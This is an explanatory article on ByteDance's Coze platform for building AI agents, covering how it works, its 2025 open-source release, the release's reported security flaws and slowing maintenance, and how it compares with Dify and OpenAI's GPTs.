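# Coze, ByteDance's platform for building AI agents, and its 2025 open-source release

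## What Coze is and how an agent is built on it

Coze, called 扣子 ("button") in China, is an online platform from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, for building chatbots and AI agents with little or no programming. An agent is a program in which a language model follows instructions and calls tools, such as a web search, to carry out a task. Coze at first called its agents bots. To build an agent, a user picks a model, writes its instructions, connects tools and documents, and publishes the result to a chat app, a website or a company's own software. ByteDance launched Coze outside China in December 2023 and inside China on 1 February 2024. It released part of the platform as open source in July 2025. In October 2026 it announced that it would withdraw the existing enterprise plans, but not Coze as a whole.

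### The problem Coze addressed

In late 2023, a language model could write a passable summary of an article but could not reliably finish a job with several steps. *份额第一却被字节下线* ("First in market share, yet ByteDance takes it offline"), a November 2026 article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives the example of a daily industry briefing. Preparing one involves searching for news, removing repeated reports, sorting the rest by topic and picking out the main points. Users typically had to find and screen the articles themselves before giving them to a model. Automating the whole process required writing code and connecting outside services, so office staff who wanted to do this had to ask a developer.

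On Coze, a subject expert could lay out the steps on a canvas and set a rule for each: which sources to search, what period to cover, or what a summary must keep. Ordinary code could handle steps with a clear right answer, such as checking a date, while the model handled only the parts that needed judgement.

As a hypothetical example of why this helps, suppose a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time, with independent errors. It then gets the whole job right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If code handles two of the steps without mistakes, that rises to about 73% (0.9³). The gain may be smaller in practice, because real errors are rarely independent and code has bugs too. The builder can also inspect each step's output separately, which makes it easier to find what went wrong.

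Coze's intended users ranged from office staff and teachers to programmers who wanted a quick prototype. *Exploring the power of Coze’s no-code platform*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, describes using Coze to build a complete application, a tutor for travel vocabulary with quizzes and personalised lessons, in a few weeks. Once the basic functions worked, adding to them went much more smoothly than in conventional programming. The thesis also reports an overload of unfamiliar terms and the lack of any tool for designing the application's own screens.

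### From the first launch to Coze Space

ByteDance came late to generative AI. It launched Coze in China days after its chief executive complained that employees had reacted too slowly to ChatGPT, TechNode reported. The press, including Feng in *TikTok owner ByteDance launches its answer to OpenAI’s GPTs*, compared the platform to GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build inside OpenAI's service. Feng also noted that OpenAI did not officially offer its services in China. Chinese users could share what they built on Coze in Feishu, ByteDance's workplace software (Lark abroad), and in WeChat, the messaging app of its rival Tencent.

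Sources differ on when Coze launched. DoNews gives December 2023. That date is consistent with OODA Loop's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Quietly Launched 4 Generative AI Apps*, a summary of a Forbes report from January 2024, which places the launch within the previous three months. KrASIA's *ByteDance launches Coze, its new AI agent platform, in beta*, an April 2025 article adapted from the Chinese outlet LatePost, dates Coze's introduction to mid-2023. That is too early for a public launch, but work on the product may have begun then.

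ByteDance began testing Coze Space, a general office agent, on 18 April 2025. TechNode uses that name, but KrASIA calls it "Coze", which is also its name for the agent-building platform. Coze Space was a new product under the existing brand, and the platform had already been open for more than a year. Both outlets report that the team compared six Chinese models, found that DeepSeek-R1 was not good enough at calling tools, and settled mainly on ByteDance's own Doubao 1.5 Pro.

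Thousands of chatbot-style apps had appeared by early 2024, but according to KrASIA, many had trouble attracting users and even more trouble keeping them. Applications built into existing workflows did better at both, so the Coze team moved from general chatbots towards agents for particular tasks. With Coze Space, it tried a design in which the user states the task and the agent works out the steps.

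### The Chinese and international versions

Coze is two services, one at coze.cn and one at coze.com, with different models, plugins and places to publish. Developers who connect their own software also need separate access to each. Coze's software kit for the Go programming language directs them to coze.com for an international access token and to coze.cn for a Chinese one.

Beijing Chuntian Zhiyun Technology operates the Chinese site. Feng traced the company to ByteDance through its parent, Beijing Douyin Information Service. Forbes reported in January 2024 that the international version of Coze and three other new apps for users outside China did not mention ByteDance on their websites or in their terms of service. A ByteDance spokesperson told Forbes that the apps ran on OpenAI's GPT technology, under a licence from Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

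The ByteDance subsidiary Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. ran three of the four apps. Another subsidiary, Poligon, which had earlier published web novels and video games, ran the fourth. OODA Loop does not identify which company ran which app, but one of them generated interactive fiction, which is close to Poligon's earlier business, so Spring is more likely to have run Coze.

Coze's *Cookies Policy*, last updated on 14 November 2023, names no company and gives only an email address for legal questions. It allows the site to record which pages visitors view most, how they use them and what errors occur, and to use the data to test new designs. Visitors can refuse some of this tracking, but not what the operator classes as strictly necessary. The policy covers visits to the website and sets no terms for the prompts and documents that builders upload, which are more sensitive for a business.

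Teaching material from Jiangnan University Library lists Doubao and DeepSeek as models for the Chinese version and GPT for the international one. *Coze Low-Code Agent Platform*, an October 2025 overview from Fun with Large Models by a former ByteDance developer, adds Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen for the Chinese version. Neither list is official, and suppliers replace their models every few months, so the available models may well have changed since.

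### The parts of an agent

According to Hong Kong Metropolitan University's user guide to the international version of Coze, building an agent starts with a name and a prompt. The builder can write the prompt by hand, setting out the agent's role and rules, or type a short description and let Coze generate a first draft. The builder also selects the model. When someone uses the agent, the model receives the prompt and the user's message, then returns either an answer or a request to call a tool. It may misread the instructions, make up a fact, or call the wrong tool with the wrong inputs. Models vary in how well they call tools, as the rejection of DeepSeek-R1 for Coze Space showed, so changing the model can break an agent even if the prompt stays the same.

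Plugins connect the agent to outside services. Coze has a store of official and user-made plugins for tasks such as drawing pictures, extracting the text of a web page or downloading a video. A plugin takes a request, such as a search phrase, and returns data, such as a list of articles. It can also return nothing or stale data, or stop working because the service behind it has changed. The Aalto thesis lists weak plugin search among Coze's limitations. Because the Chinese version's plugins rely on Chinese services and the international version's on foreign sites, a builder who moves an agent between versions may have to replace its plugins.

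The knowledge base holds the builder's own text, tables and images, and accepts formats that include PDF, Word and Excel. Coze splits each document into passages, using a segmentation strategy the builder selects, and indexes them. When a user asks a question, Coze finds the passages that match it best and sends them to the model with the question. Systems of this kind usually convert the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then compare them to give each passage a similarity score. BestHub's *Mastering Coze Knowledge Base*, a reposted tutorial, describes a test in which the agent displays these scores and ranks the passages by them.

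The accuracy of an answer depends heavily on where documents are split into passages. If a price list ends up in one passage and the conditions for a discount in another, the search may find only the prices, and the model will then give a price that does not apply. Errors from an out-of-date document are harder to notice because the search itself works correctly.

Memory on Coze holds information that differs between users, while the documents in a knowledge base are the same for everyone and users cannot edit them. Memory consists of variables, a database and a long-term record of conversations, and BestHub describes it as tied to the individual user and closed to other agents. A travel agent built on Coze might keep its hotel descriptions in the knowledge base and a customer's dislike of early flights in memory. Details from conversations are stored as given and may no longer be true when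 the agent retrieves them. The Aalto thesis reports limitations in database integration and in the steps that run code, and most of the difficulties in building its application arose in this part, which users do not see.

A workflow is a fixed sequence of steps, which the builder draws as connected boxes. Each box takes the output of an earlier one, processes it and passes on the result. *数字人 + 虚拟主播 +AI 视频 +AI 音频 +AI 产品造型* (Tsinghua University Press, 2026), a Chinese textbook on AI-made media, gives a small example that turns a script into speech in five boxes: a start box, a code step, a plugin that synthesises the voice, a plugin that measures the recording's length, and an end box. The builder then uses this workflow as part of a larger one that makes a stick-figure video. The book presents this method as better than one-click video generators because it gives the user more control. The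 connections between boxes are the weak points. If a code step outputs a single block of text where the next box needs a list, the workflow stops or continues with unusable data.

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (2025) gives some idea of how often these workflows fail. Its dataset contains 307 records of failed runs from ten workflows, five of them on Coze. In 100 test queries each, a Coze assistant that answered product questions failed 34 times, one that did market research failed 29 times and one that analysed industries failed 20 times. The researchers wrote these queries themselves, so the rates do not apply to Coze workflows in general. Still, one failure in every three to five queries is far too many for a workflow that runs unattended.

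The builder tests an agent by typing questions into a panel next to the settings and reading the replies. This is quick but covers only what the builder thinks to ask. ByteDance's own team also had a tool called Coze Luopan (Coze Loop in English), which follows an application from development to deployment. ByteDance included an edition of it in the July 2025 release.

Once an agent is finished, its builder can publish it to the apps where people will use it. The Chinese version of Coze publishes to channels including Feishu, WeChat customer service, WeChat public accounts and the Doubao chatbot. The international version publishes to Discord, Telegram, Slack and others. A company can also run an agent or a workflow from its own systems through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other software, and either wait for the result or collect it later.

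Two failures appear only at this stage. The first is that the agent stops when the credits run out. A setting determines whether the builder or the user pays for each message. Running out is common enough that *Coze Helper*, an interface from the chip maker Espressif for connecting devices to Coze, has a specific signal for it. The second is that an access token can be exposed. In the Hong Kong guide, the builder puts an agent on a website by pasting a personal access token, which works like a password, into the page's code, where any visitor can view the source and copy it. A builder who uses this method should give the token the narrowest permissions and an early expiry date.

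### A daily briefing, step by step

DoNews' briefing shows how the parts work together. Suppose an analyst at a battery company builds a workflow that summarizes the day's industry news for colleagues on Feishu. The figures in this example are made up.

| Step | What runs it | What comes out | How a story can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for news | Plugin | 60 articles | The source is not on the list, or the article uses other words |
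| Keep today's articles | Code | 25 articles | The date is absent or in another time zone |
| Remove duplicates | Code | 16 articles | Two different events have nearly the same headline |
| Sort and summarise | Model | A briefing under four headings | The model skips the story or folds it into another |
| Publish | Feishu connection | A message to colleagues | The message is too long and loses its end |

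A colleague asks why the briefing left out a fire at a supplier's factory, so the analyst opens the results of each step in turn. The article is among the 60 that the search found, so the search terms are fine, but it is not among the 25 that passed the date check. It went online at 7 a.m. in Beijing on 5 March, but its timestamp is in Coordinated Universal Time, eight hours behind, and reads 11 p.m. on 4 March. The code therefore dropped it as the previous day's news. Adding one line that converts times before comparing them fixes the problem and also keeps every other early-morning story that the filter would have discarded.

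If the fire had been missing from the 60 articles, the analyst would have widened the search. If it had been among the 16 but not in the briefing, the model would have been at fault, and a sensible fix would be to require one line for each article and add a code step that counts the lines. With a single prompt for the whole job, the analyst would have seen only the finished briefing and could have done little more than reword the prompt. Separate steps only help with the repair once someone notices that a story is missing.

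### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps

In the briefing, the analyst, not the model, decided the order of work in advance. A self-directed agent instead receives a goal and a set of tools, picks a first step, and uses the result to pick the next. Coze lets a builder combine the two approaches by attaching a workflow to an agent, which then calls it much as it would call a plugin.

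DoNews uses a check on a company's revenue figures to explain how a workflow differs from a model that can call tools. In a workflow, the builder must specify beforehand what happens when two numbers disagree. If the cause is one the builder never considered, such as a change in accounting method, the workflow has no branch for it. The model might instead open the financial report, find a note about the change and follow it up. But its route may differ from one run to the next, so a builder who finds an error cannot fix one step and expect the next run to be right.

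Coze Space made the self-directed design available to ordinary users in April 2025. A member of the Coze team compared its agent to "an inexperienced intern". The agent had two modes. In exploration mode, it started work immediately. In planning mode, it first listed steps for the user to approve and kept asking for input as it worked. LatePost's testers found planning mode better for complicated jobs.

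When testers asked for US tariff rates on several goods, including T-shirts, bibles and antibiotics, the agent consulted government sources and gave correct rates for two of them and outdated rates for the rest. OpenAI's Deep Research did only slightly better on the same request. ByteDance had also developed a more specialised agent with the brokerage Huatai Securities and connected it to a financial database. This agent analysed the effect of US–China tariffs on the battery maker CATL. It divided the task into six phases by itself and produced a report in about 40 minutes that was mostly accurate but contained a few invented details.

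## What ByteDance open-sourced, and how secure and maintained the code is

On 25 and 26 July 2025, ByteDance published the source code of two Coze tools. Coze Studio is the open-source edition of the platform for building agents, and Coze Loop is the open-source edition of the team's tool for testing agents and monitoring them in use. ByteDance had already made public Eino, a framework written in Go. Eino handles the calls to language models, so the rest of the code does not need a separate version for each model supplier. On 26 July, the software index ecosyste.ms listed Coze Studio as public under the Apache 2.0 licence.

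### What the licence allows

Apache 2.0 is one of the most permissive licences in common use. A company may run the code, change it, keep its changes private, sell products built on it and offer the software to paying customers as an online service. Anyone who passes the code on must keep the copyright and licence notices and mark the files they changed.

TMTPOST's *ByteDance Open-Sources AI Agent Development Platform “Coze”* (2025) mentions patent licences as well as commercial use. Without a patent licence, a company could publish code and later sue its users over a patent that the code uses. Under Apache 2.0, each contributor also licenses any of its patents that its own contribution would infringe. Anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent loses this patent licence.

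ByteDance cannot revoke the licence for versions it has already published. But the licence comes without a warranty, and it doesn't cover the language models or the Coze name. DEV.co's *coze-studio*, a profile by a software agency, advises commercial users to check the licences of the third-party packages that Coze Studio depends on.

### From download to a first agent

Installing Coze Studio takes a few minutes, according to Wilson's *What exactly did Coze open source this time?*, a hands-on review from the day of the announcement. The operator installs Docker, which runs each piece of software in its own container, then downloads the code, configures at least one language model, and starts everything with a single command. After registering in a browser with an email address and password, the operator can create an agent much as on the hosted platform.

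Coze Studio's *Model configuration* lists the supported models, which include Doubao (through Volcano Engine's Ark service), OpenAI's models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Gemini and Claude. Operators can also use Ollama to run open models on their own hardware. To connect an online model, they enter the supplier's web address and an access key. Agents identify each model by an ID number, so changing the ID of a model in use can break every agent that uses it.

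The choice of model also determines where the data goes. With an online supplier, each request sends the user's message and any passages retrieved from the knowledge base outside the company. A company that self-hosts to keep its documents in-house therefore needs both a local language model and a local embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers for searching.

The stated minimum is 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory. That sounds like a small program, but Coze Studio has many parts. Users see a web interface written in React and TypeScript, and a server written in Go does the work behind it. 极客工具 XTool (2025), in *深度评测智能体平台Coze Studio* ("An in-depth review of the agent platform Coze Studio"), lists the services that this server needs:

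| Service | What it does |
|---|---|
| MySQL | Stores the main records |
| Redis | Keeps frequently used data at hand |
| Elasticsearch | Searches text |
| Milvus | Stores the number lists for knowledge-base passages |
| MinIO | Stores files |
| NSQ | Queues jobs |
| etcd | Holds shared configuration |

Sherry (2026), in *读完 Coze 开源版,我有几个问题没想通* ("After reading open-source Coze, I have a few questions I can't work out"), finds the seven supporting services hard to reconcile with the claim that the project is lightweight. Sherry argues that a single PostgreSQL database with extensions could have replaced MySQL, Milvus and Elasticsearch. The minimum hardware is probably enough for one person to try the software, but not to run a language model on the same machine. A company with many users and documents would probably need much more.

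### What the open-source edition lacks

The project's feature list, which Wilson reproduces, covers most of what a builder needs for a text-based agent. Users can connect models, build and publish agents, applications and workflows, and manage plugins, knowledge bases, databases and prompts. Other software can call the agents through an API, and developers can use a software development kit (SDK) to add a chat window to their own products.

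Wilson compared this edition with the Chinese hosted version and found several features only in the latter:

- a visual designer for an application's screens
- agents made up of several cooperating agents
- voice input and output
- workflow steps that generate images and other media

The feature list also includes no equivalent of the hosted platform's direct publishing to apps such as Feishu and WeChat. Users could not export applications or workflows from the hosted version to the open-source one, so a company that wanted to move its agents in-house would have had to rebuild them.

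Later versions have fixed some early gaps. For example, XTool complained in August 2025 that adding a model meant editing a configuration file by hand, and there is now an administration page for this. Wilson thought the core was already good enough for workflow agents and that critics were asking too much of a project one day old. That seems fair for a developer who can write the missing parts, but an office worker who chose Coze to avoid programming would get much less out of this edition.

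### Testing an agent with Coze Loop

Coze Loop lets a builder test an agent more systematically than by typing questions into the panel next to its settings. According to the project's README, coze-dev's *Coze Loop*, the open-source edition contains the core features of the commercial one. It is installed separately, has its own model settings, and also connects to models through Eino.

In Coze Loop, the builder saves each wording of a prompt as a numbered version, so that later results can be matched to the exact text that produced them. An evaluation set holds the test questions, usually with notes on what a good answer must contain. An evaluator, which in systems of this kind is often a second language model with marking instructions, scores the answers for a quality such as accuracy or conciseness. An experiment runs a prompt or an agent on the whole set and collects the scores. To see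 why an answer failed, the builder opens its trace, a step-by-step record of the run that includes model calls, tool calls and errors.

In an invented example, an analyst's daily briefing left out a factory fire. The current prompt asks for a summary of the day's news, and a new version asks for one line on every article. The analyst collects the articles from 40 past days and notes the one story each briefing must include. The evaluator passes a briefing if it reports that story accurately.

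| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 29 days | 2 days |
| **Old prompt fails** | 7 days | 2 days |

The old prompt passes on 31 days (78%) and the new one on 36 (90%). But their results differ on only nine days, and the new prompt passes on seven of those. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time. The new prompt is probably better, but the analyst should test more days before relying on it.

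The traces from the two days when the new prompt did worse are also worth checking. If, for example, the model wrote a line for every article but reached its length limit before the important one, the analyst could ask for shorter lines, save that as a third version and run the experiment again. But each revision fits the prompt more closely to these 40 days, so the final comparison should use days that were not used for the revisions.

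Such scores are weaker evidence about safety. Suppose an agent refuses all 200 test questions designed to make it reveal private data. Its true failure rate could still be 1.5%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 200 (0.985²⁰⁰). At 10,000 similar requests a month, it would leak data about 150 times. This calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test questions, but an attacker will look for ones the tester did not think of. The evaluator can also mark a harmful answer as safe.

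Testing an agent's answers also doesn't show whether the server is secure. The agent could refuse every improper request while a flaw in Coze Studio lets another user read the agent's database directly.

### The security record

Coze Studio's developers acknowledged several of these risks themselves. In the README, as DEV.co reports, they advise a security assessment before anyone puts the software on a public network. They name four dangers:

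- **Open registration.** Anyone who can reach the site may be able to create an account.
- **Python code execution.** Workflows can run code that users write, and without isolation this code may reach the rest of the server.
- **Server-side request forgery.** A user gets the server to send requests to internal systems that the user could not reach directly.
- **Access to other users' data.** The server may fail to check whether a user has the right to open a particular item.

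The developers also made the default settings safer. According to the change list *coze-dev/coze-studio v0.2.5*, that version added risk notices, limited default access to the local machine and stopped exposing the supporting services' network ports.

Security researchers have since reported flaws in the same areas. The table below lists each flaw by its number in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The scores, from 0 to 10, use version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The last four rows come from *Coze Studio*, a vuln.today page that collects such reports.

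| Flaw | Published | Versions affected | CVSS 4.0 score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-9604: encryption keys in the public code | 28 August 2025 | Up to 0.2.4 | 6.3 (Medium) | Patch available |
| CVE-2026-7023: SQL injection | 26 April 2026 | Up to 0.5.1 | 5.3 (Medium) or 2.1 (Low) | None confirmed |
| CVE-2026-92788: access to other workspaces' data tables | 16 September 2026 | Up to 0.5.1 | 8.7 (High) | None listed |
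| CVE-2026-92795: server-side request forgery | 16 September 2026 | Up to 0.5.1 | 7.1 (High) | None listed |
| CVE-2026-77934: user code runs without isolation | 20 October 2026 | Before 0.5.0 | 8.7 (High) | Version 0.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-77935: access to other users' workflows | 20 October 2026 | Up to 0.5.1 | 8.7 (High) | None listed |

#### Hard-coded keys

Early versions of Coze Studio had the encryption keys for plugin logins and access tokens written into the source code, so every installation shared them and anyone could read them. *CVE-2025-9604 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes an attack as difficult and recommends a patch. It also quotes the developers, who replied to the report by promising to let users manage their own keys.

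They appear to have kept that promise. The settings file that XTool published in August 2025 has a field for each key, but the fields come filled with sample values. Those values are also public, so an operator who leaves them unchanged still has the original problem.

#### SQL injection

Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a user's text into a command, a malicious user can write text that changes the command. VulDB's *ByteDance coze-studio databaseTool database_impl.go ExecuteSQL sql injection* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-7023, reports such a flaw in the part of Coze Studio that runs database commands for agents. Attack code is public. VulDB contacted ByteDance before publishing and received no response.

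Databases rate the flaw's severity differently. VulDB scores it 5.3 on CVSS 4.0 and 6.3 on the older CVSS 3.1, both Medium. OSV's *CVE-2026-7023* (2026) and *CVE-2026-7023* (2026) from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, give 2.1 (Low) on CVSS 4.0. OSV and VulDB describe the flaw in identical terms, so the score is probably lower because the public attack code is only a demonstration, which reduces a CVSS 4.0 score. PT Security's *PT-2026-35204 · Unknown · Coze-Studio* (2026) gives 8.8 (High) on CVSS 3.1 because it rates the possible damage to the data as serious rather than limited.

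An attacker needs an account, but no special rights. That requirement is a real barrier on a company's internal server with closed registration, but hardly one on a public site where anyone can register.

It is unclear whether a fix exists. Version 0.5.1 included a repair for an SQL injection in the same area of the code, yet the official record lists 0.5.1 as affected. The repair may have missed one route, or the record may be wrong. PT Security advises updating to a version later than 0.5.1, but the public trackers list no such release. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7023* lists no official patch and no known attacks. Until ByteDance clarifies this, operators should assume that 0.5.1 is vulnerable.

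#### The reports of autumn 2026

The four later flaws have higher scores and closely match the dangers described in the README. Two of them let a user reach another user's data or workflows on the same installation. vuln.today rates the practical risk of both as low when only one organisation uses the installation. The risk is highest for a business that uses the permissive licence to host Coze Studio for many customers, because any customer could attack the others.

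The code execution flaw is the only one of the four with a listed fix. Before version 0.5.0, workflow code ran directly on the server by default, where it could reach passwords and model keys. Version 0.5.0 made an isolated environment the default. An old settings file may still select the unsafe mode after an upgrade, so operators who keep one should check that setting.

### Releases and maintenance

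Development was fast at first. releasealert.dev's *coze-dev/coze-studio* lists 13 releases, including betas, about two weeks apart on average. The latest, version 0.5.1, came out on 5 February 2026 with 36 listed changes, including fixes for a password reset fault and missing permission checks.

Then the work slowed and apparently stopped. In summer 2026, DEV.co dated the last update to 20 April and counted 523 open issues (unclosed bug reports and requests). The tracker page *coze-dev/coze-studio*, from August 2026, gives the same date for the last code change and shows no accepted contributions in the previous 30 days. The vulnerability reports of September and October still list 0.5.1 as the newest affected version, so there had probably been no newer release by then.

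DEV.co's "Active" rating for the project's maintenance is hard to accept. The last known code change came six days before CVE-2026-7023 was published, and at least three more serious flaws without a listed fix have followed. ByteDance may be working on a new version in private, but operators cannot install it.

The licence allows anyone to publish a repaired copy, so outside developers could in principle take over. Sherry doubts that the project suits them, because its database, programming language, web framework and model framework are all ones that ByteDance's engineers already used, and newcomers must learn several of them before making even a small change. Sherry concludes that ByteDance released its internal code largely as it was, without redesigning it for a community.

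### What passes to the self-hoster

On the hosted platform, ByteDance runs the servers, fixes the code and controls who can sign up. A company that installs Coze Studio takes on this work. It must also back up the data, pay the model supplier and keep the supporting services up to date, because they can have their own security flaws.

Some of the work of securing an installation is configuration. A careful operator would keep the installation on a private network, close registration except for approved email addresses, replace the sample keys and passwords, and run workflow code only in the isolated environment. Firewall rules can stop the server from sending requests to internal systems it does not need. Organisations that do not trust each other should have separate installations.

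The operator also becomes responsible for personal data. If the company runs Coze Loop as well, its traces can contain everything from a user's question to the agent's answer, including any customer details. The company has to decide who may read these records and when to delete them.

Repairing the code is the hardest duty for an operator to take on. XTool's company had built its own knowledge-base system partly to have full control over how quickly it could respond to faults. XTool also points out that a company that modifies an open-source product has to carry its changes into every later version. With Coze Studio, the operator may now also have to write the security fixes, or pay someone who knows Go to do it.

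## Who took up Coze, and how it compares with Dify and OpenAI's GPTs

Coze Studio attracted thousands of developers within days of its release, but interest has since fallen sharply. The usual measure is stars on GitHub, the site where ByteDance published the code. Changelog Nightly, a daily email about popular code, listed Coze Studio with 4,660 stars and Coze Loop with 1,059 on 26 July 2025, in the issue *coze-loop, Crystal-Loaders, resumePolice, nimki, drizzle-query-logger and more!* (2025). The previous day's issue gave Coze Studio 1,186. SourcePulse's *coze-studio* and Star History's *coze-dev/coze-studio*, two pages that track GitHub projects, give later counts.

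| Date | Coze Studio's stars | Latest gain | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | 4,660 | 2,778 in a day | 2,778 |
| About December 2025 | 18,733 | 546 in 30 days | 18 |
| 23 November 2026 | About 21,800 | 25 in a week | 4 |

Coze Loop, the tool for testing agents, had about 5,200 stars around December 2025, according to the GitHub page of coze-dev, ByteDance's account for the project. Far fewer developers had bookmarked it than the tool for building agents.

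GitHub star counts for Coze Studio in mid-2026 differ. flag92's *Coze Studio*, a software directory entry, gives about 20,800 for 17 May. The tracker page *coze-dev/coze-studio* gives 20,840 for mid-August, and DEV.co gives 21,100 for an unspecified day that summer. The August count was probably collected earlier, since it would otherwise mean almost no growth in three months. In 2026, GitHub also restricted access to the lists of people who had starred a project. GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) explains that some tools had used those lists to track growth, so the restriction may account for part of the difference.

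A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add without downloading the software, and a company can run the software on fifty servers without adding one. The slowdown in new stars therefore means that few new developers are taking notice of Coze Studio, but it isn't a measure of how many existing users have stopped using it.

### Dify's larger following

Dify is an independent platform for building language-model applications, which customers can also host themselves. It launched in 2023, two years before Coze Studio, and has a much larger following than Coze Studio does. Dify had more than 116,000 GitHub stars in October 2025, according to Duan's *Dify "Open Source" License* (2025), and 158,900 a year later, according to Star History's *langgenius/dify*. It gained 752 stars in the week to 19 October 2026, and its developers uploaded code 66 times that week, while Coze Studio's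 developers uploaded none in the week to 23 November.

Dify also publishes figures closer to actual use. In its March 2026 funding announcement, the company reports that its software runs on more than 1.4 million machines, and that over 2,000 teams and 280 enterprises build on its commercial versions. It names the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novartis among them. The announcement doesn't explain how Dify counts machines, and a brief trial may count as much as a system in daily use. There appears to be no comparable public figure for Coze Studio.

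Wilson noticed on the day of the release that users of Dify and n8n, another workflow automation tool, reacted more actively than Coze's own users. Wilson attributes this to many Coze users having little need to run the software themselves. That seems plausible, since most of them had chosen a hosted service.

### Use of the hosted service

About 4.58 million people visited Coze in June 2025, the month before the open-source release, according to Feifan Research, a Chinese market research firm. DoNews reported the figure, citing the technology site InfoQ. It includes people who only tried someone else's agent or looked around once. In the Coze Studio README, ByteDance claims that the platform has served tens of thousands of enterprises and millions of developers. "Developers" probably means anyone who has built something on Coze, and "served" can include customers who have since left.

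MaybeAI argues in *Is This the End for AI Configuration Platforms?* that Coze was already losing its audience. It says people without technical skills found the drag-and-drop settings cumbersome, programmers found the platform too restrictive, and both groups gradually left. MaybeAI sells a competing product, but its criticism could still be right, because a single month's visitor count can't show whether use was rising or falling.

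There are few documented deployments of Coze. Quectel's *Coze Platform Websocket Quecpython Access* (2026) describes a voice chatbot that runs on the company's wireless modules and connects to hosted Coze. Users can wake it by voice, interrupt it and change how it sounds. Like Espressif's interface for connecting devices to Coze, the chatbot is a component for other manufacturers' devices. It shows that Coze works in such devices, but not how many people use them.

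XTool's trial of Coze Studio on a company intranet is the closest thing to a deployment account. XTool found it an excellent project to learn from but advised further evaluation before using it in production. There is also little research on Coze agents. The 2025 study of workflow failures measured the reliability of five Coze workflows but did not measure how widely companies use them.

### What ByteDance stood to gain

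ByteDance's official explanation, quoted by Wilson, is that it wanted to lower the barriers to building agents and encourage collaboration and knowledge sharing. Wilson guesses that ByteDance also hoped that developers who learned to build agents the Coze way would make it an industry standard, and that free code would bring customers to Volcano Engine, its cloud business, because running an agent in serious use requires computing power, models and storage.

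A hypothetical manufacturer with 400 employees wants an assistant that answers questions from its supplier contracts and personnel files. It can use Coze Studio for free, but if it connects the assistant to Doubao through Volcano Engine's Ark service, it pays ByteDance for every question. At five questions per employee per working day, it would send about 42,000 questions a month, most with several passages of text. If the manufacturer runs an open model on its own servers instead, ByteDance earns nothing from those questions.

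The settings file that XTool published is consistent with this guess. It selects Ark as the model supplier and Volcano Engine for reading text in images. It also offers Volcano Engine's file storage and vector database as alternatives to the free ones. But operators can change all of these settings, and ByteDance's engineers may simply have kept the services they already used, as Sherry suspects they did with the database.

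Large customers often test an idea on Coze, then build their own system on open-source software or buy computing power directly, because they want control over their data, according to DoNews. It gives no figures for how many do. This would have given ByteDance a further reason to release the code, since free code might have kept some of these customers on Volcano Engine, but ByteDance has not confirmed that this was a motive.

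Coze Studio now looks less likely to set a standard. It has had no known code changes since April 2026, which suggests that Wilson was wrong to predict it would not be a "one-off KPI project", meaning one that a team publishes to meet an internal target and then neglects.

### The products side by side

The table below compares Coze with Dify and GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI is retiring. It lists hosted Coze and Coze Studio separately because they differ on most points that matter to a company with confidential documents.

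| | Hosted Coze | Coze Studio | Dify | GPTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who hosts the agent | ByteDance | The customer | Dify or the customer | OpenAI |
| Models | A list chosen by ByteDance | Many suppliers, or local models | Many suppliers, or local models | OpenAI's only |
| Fixing steps in advance | Workflows | Workflows | Workflows | Written instructions only |
| Where people use it | Chat apps, websites, other software | Other software, through an API or SDK | A ready-made chat window or other software | ChatGPT |
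| Licence | Closed service | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 with extra conditions | Closed service |
| Testing | Test panel and Coze Loop | Test panel and Coze Loop, installed separately | Debugging and monitoring tools | Preview panel |
| Who pays | Builder or user, after a free allowance | The operator, for servers and models | The operator, or a subscriber to a paid version | The builder, for a plan that allows editing |

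The ability to fix steps matters for the manufacturer's assistant. On Coze or Dify, the builder could make a workflow that looks up the employee's department, searches only the documents open to that department, and has the model answer from what it finds. A code step could then block any answer that doesn't cite a document. In a GPT, the builder would have to write these rules as instructions, and the model might ignore one of them, which is too great a risk when the rules control access to personnel files.

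Model choice affects testing as well as cost. When OpenAI retires a model, it automatically moves GPTs to a similar current one, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. An assistant that passed the manufacturer's tests in spring could therefore answer differently in autumn, even if nobody at the company had changed it. If the manufacturer runs a model on its own servers, it decides when to switch and can repeat the tests first.

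Hosted Coze offers the most places to publish agents. TMTPOST's *字节的AI战略收拢* ("ByteDance consolidates its AI strategy"), a November 2026 commentary, says one-click publishing to Feishu, WeChat and Douyin helped attract developers. flag92 lists publishing to WeChat and Lark as a strength of Coze Studio, but that feature probably belongs to the hosted version. GPTs work only inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI tells anyone who wants an assistant on a website to use its API.

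### Coze Studio and Dify in use

XTool's August 2025 trial, which used version 0.3.11 of Coze Studio's server image, is the most detailed hands-on comparison. XTool found the platform more complete and flexible than Dify or MaxKB, another open-source tool for company knowledge bases. It praised a screen that displays each passage next to the original document, which makes it easier to see where splitting the document has separated a contract clause from its exceptions. It also liked the built-in database, which agents can read and write without hand-written SQL.

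The same trial found several weaknesses. Coze Studio could split documents by length, separator or paragraph, but it couldn't call a company's own splitting program, and simple rules often split complex business documents badly. It had no tool for improving prompts, and its plugins did not follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It also lacked a ready-made chat window, which Dify and MaxKB supplied, so the manufacturer would have needed a developer to build one with the SDK. Later versions fixed XTool's complaint about adding models and may have fixed some of these problems too.

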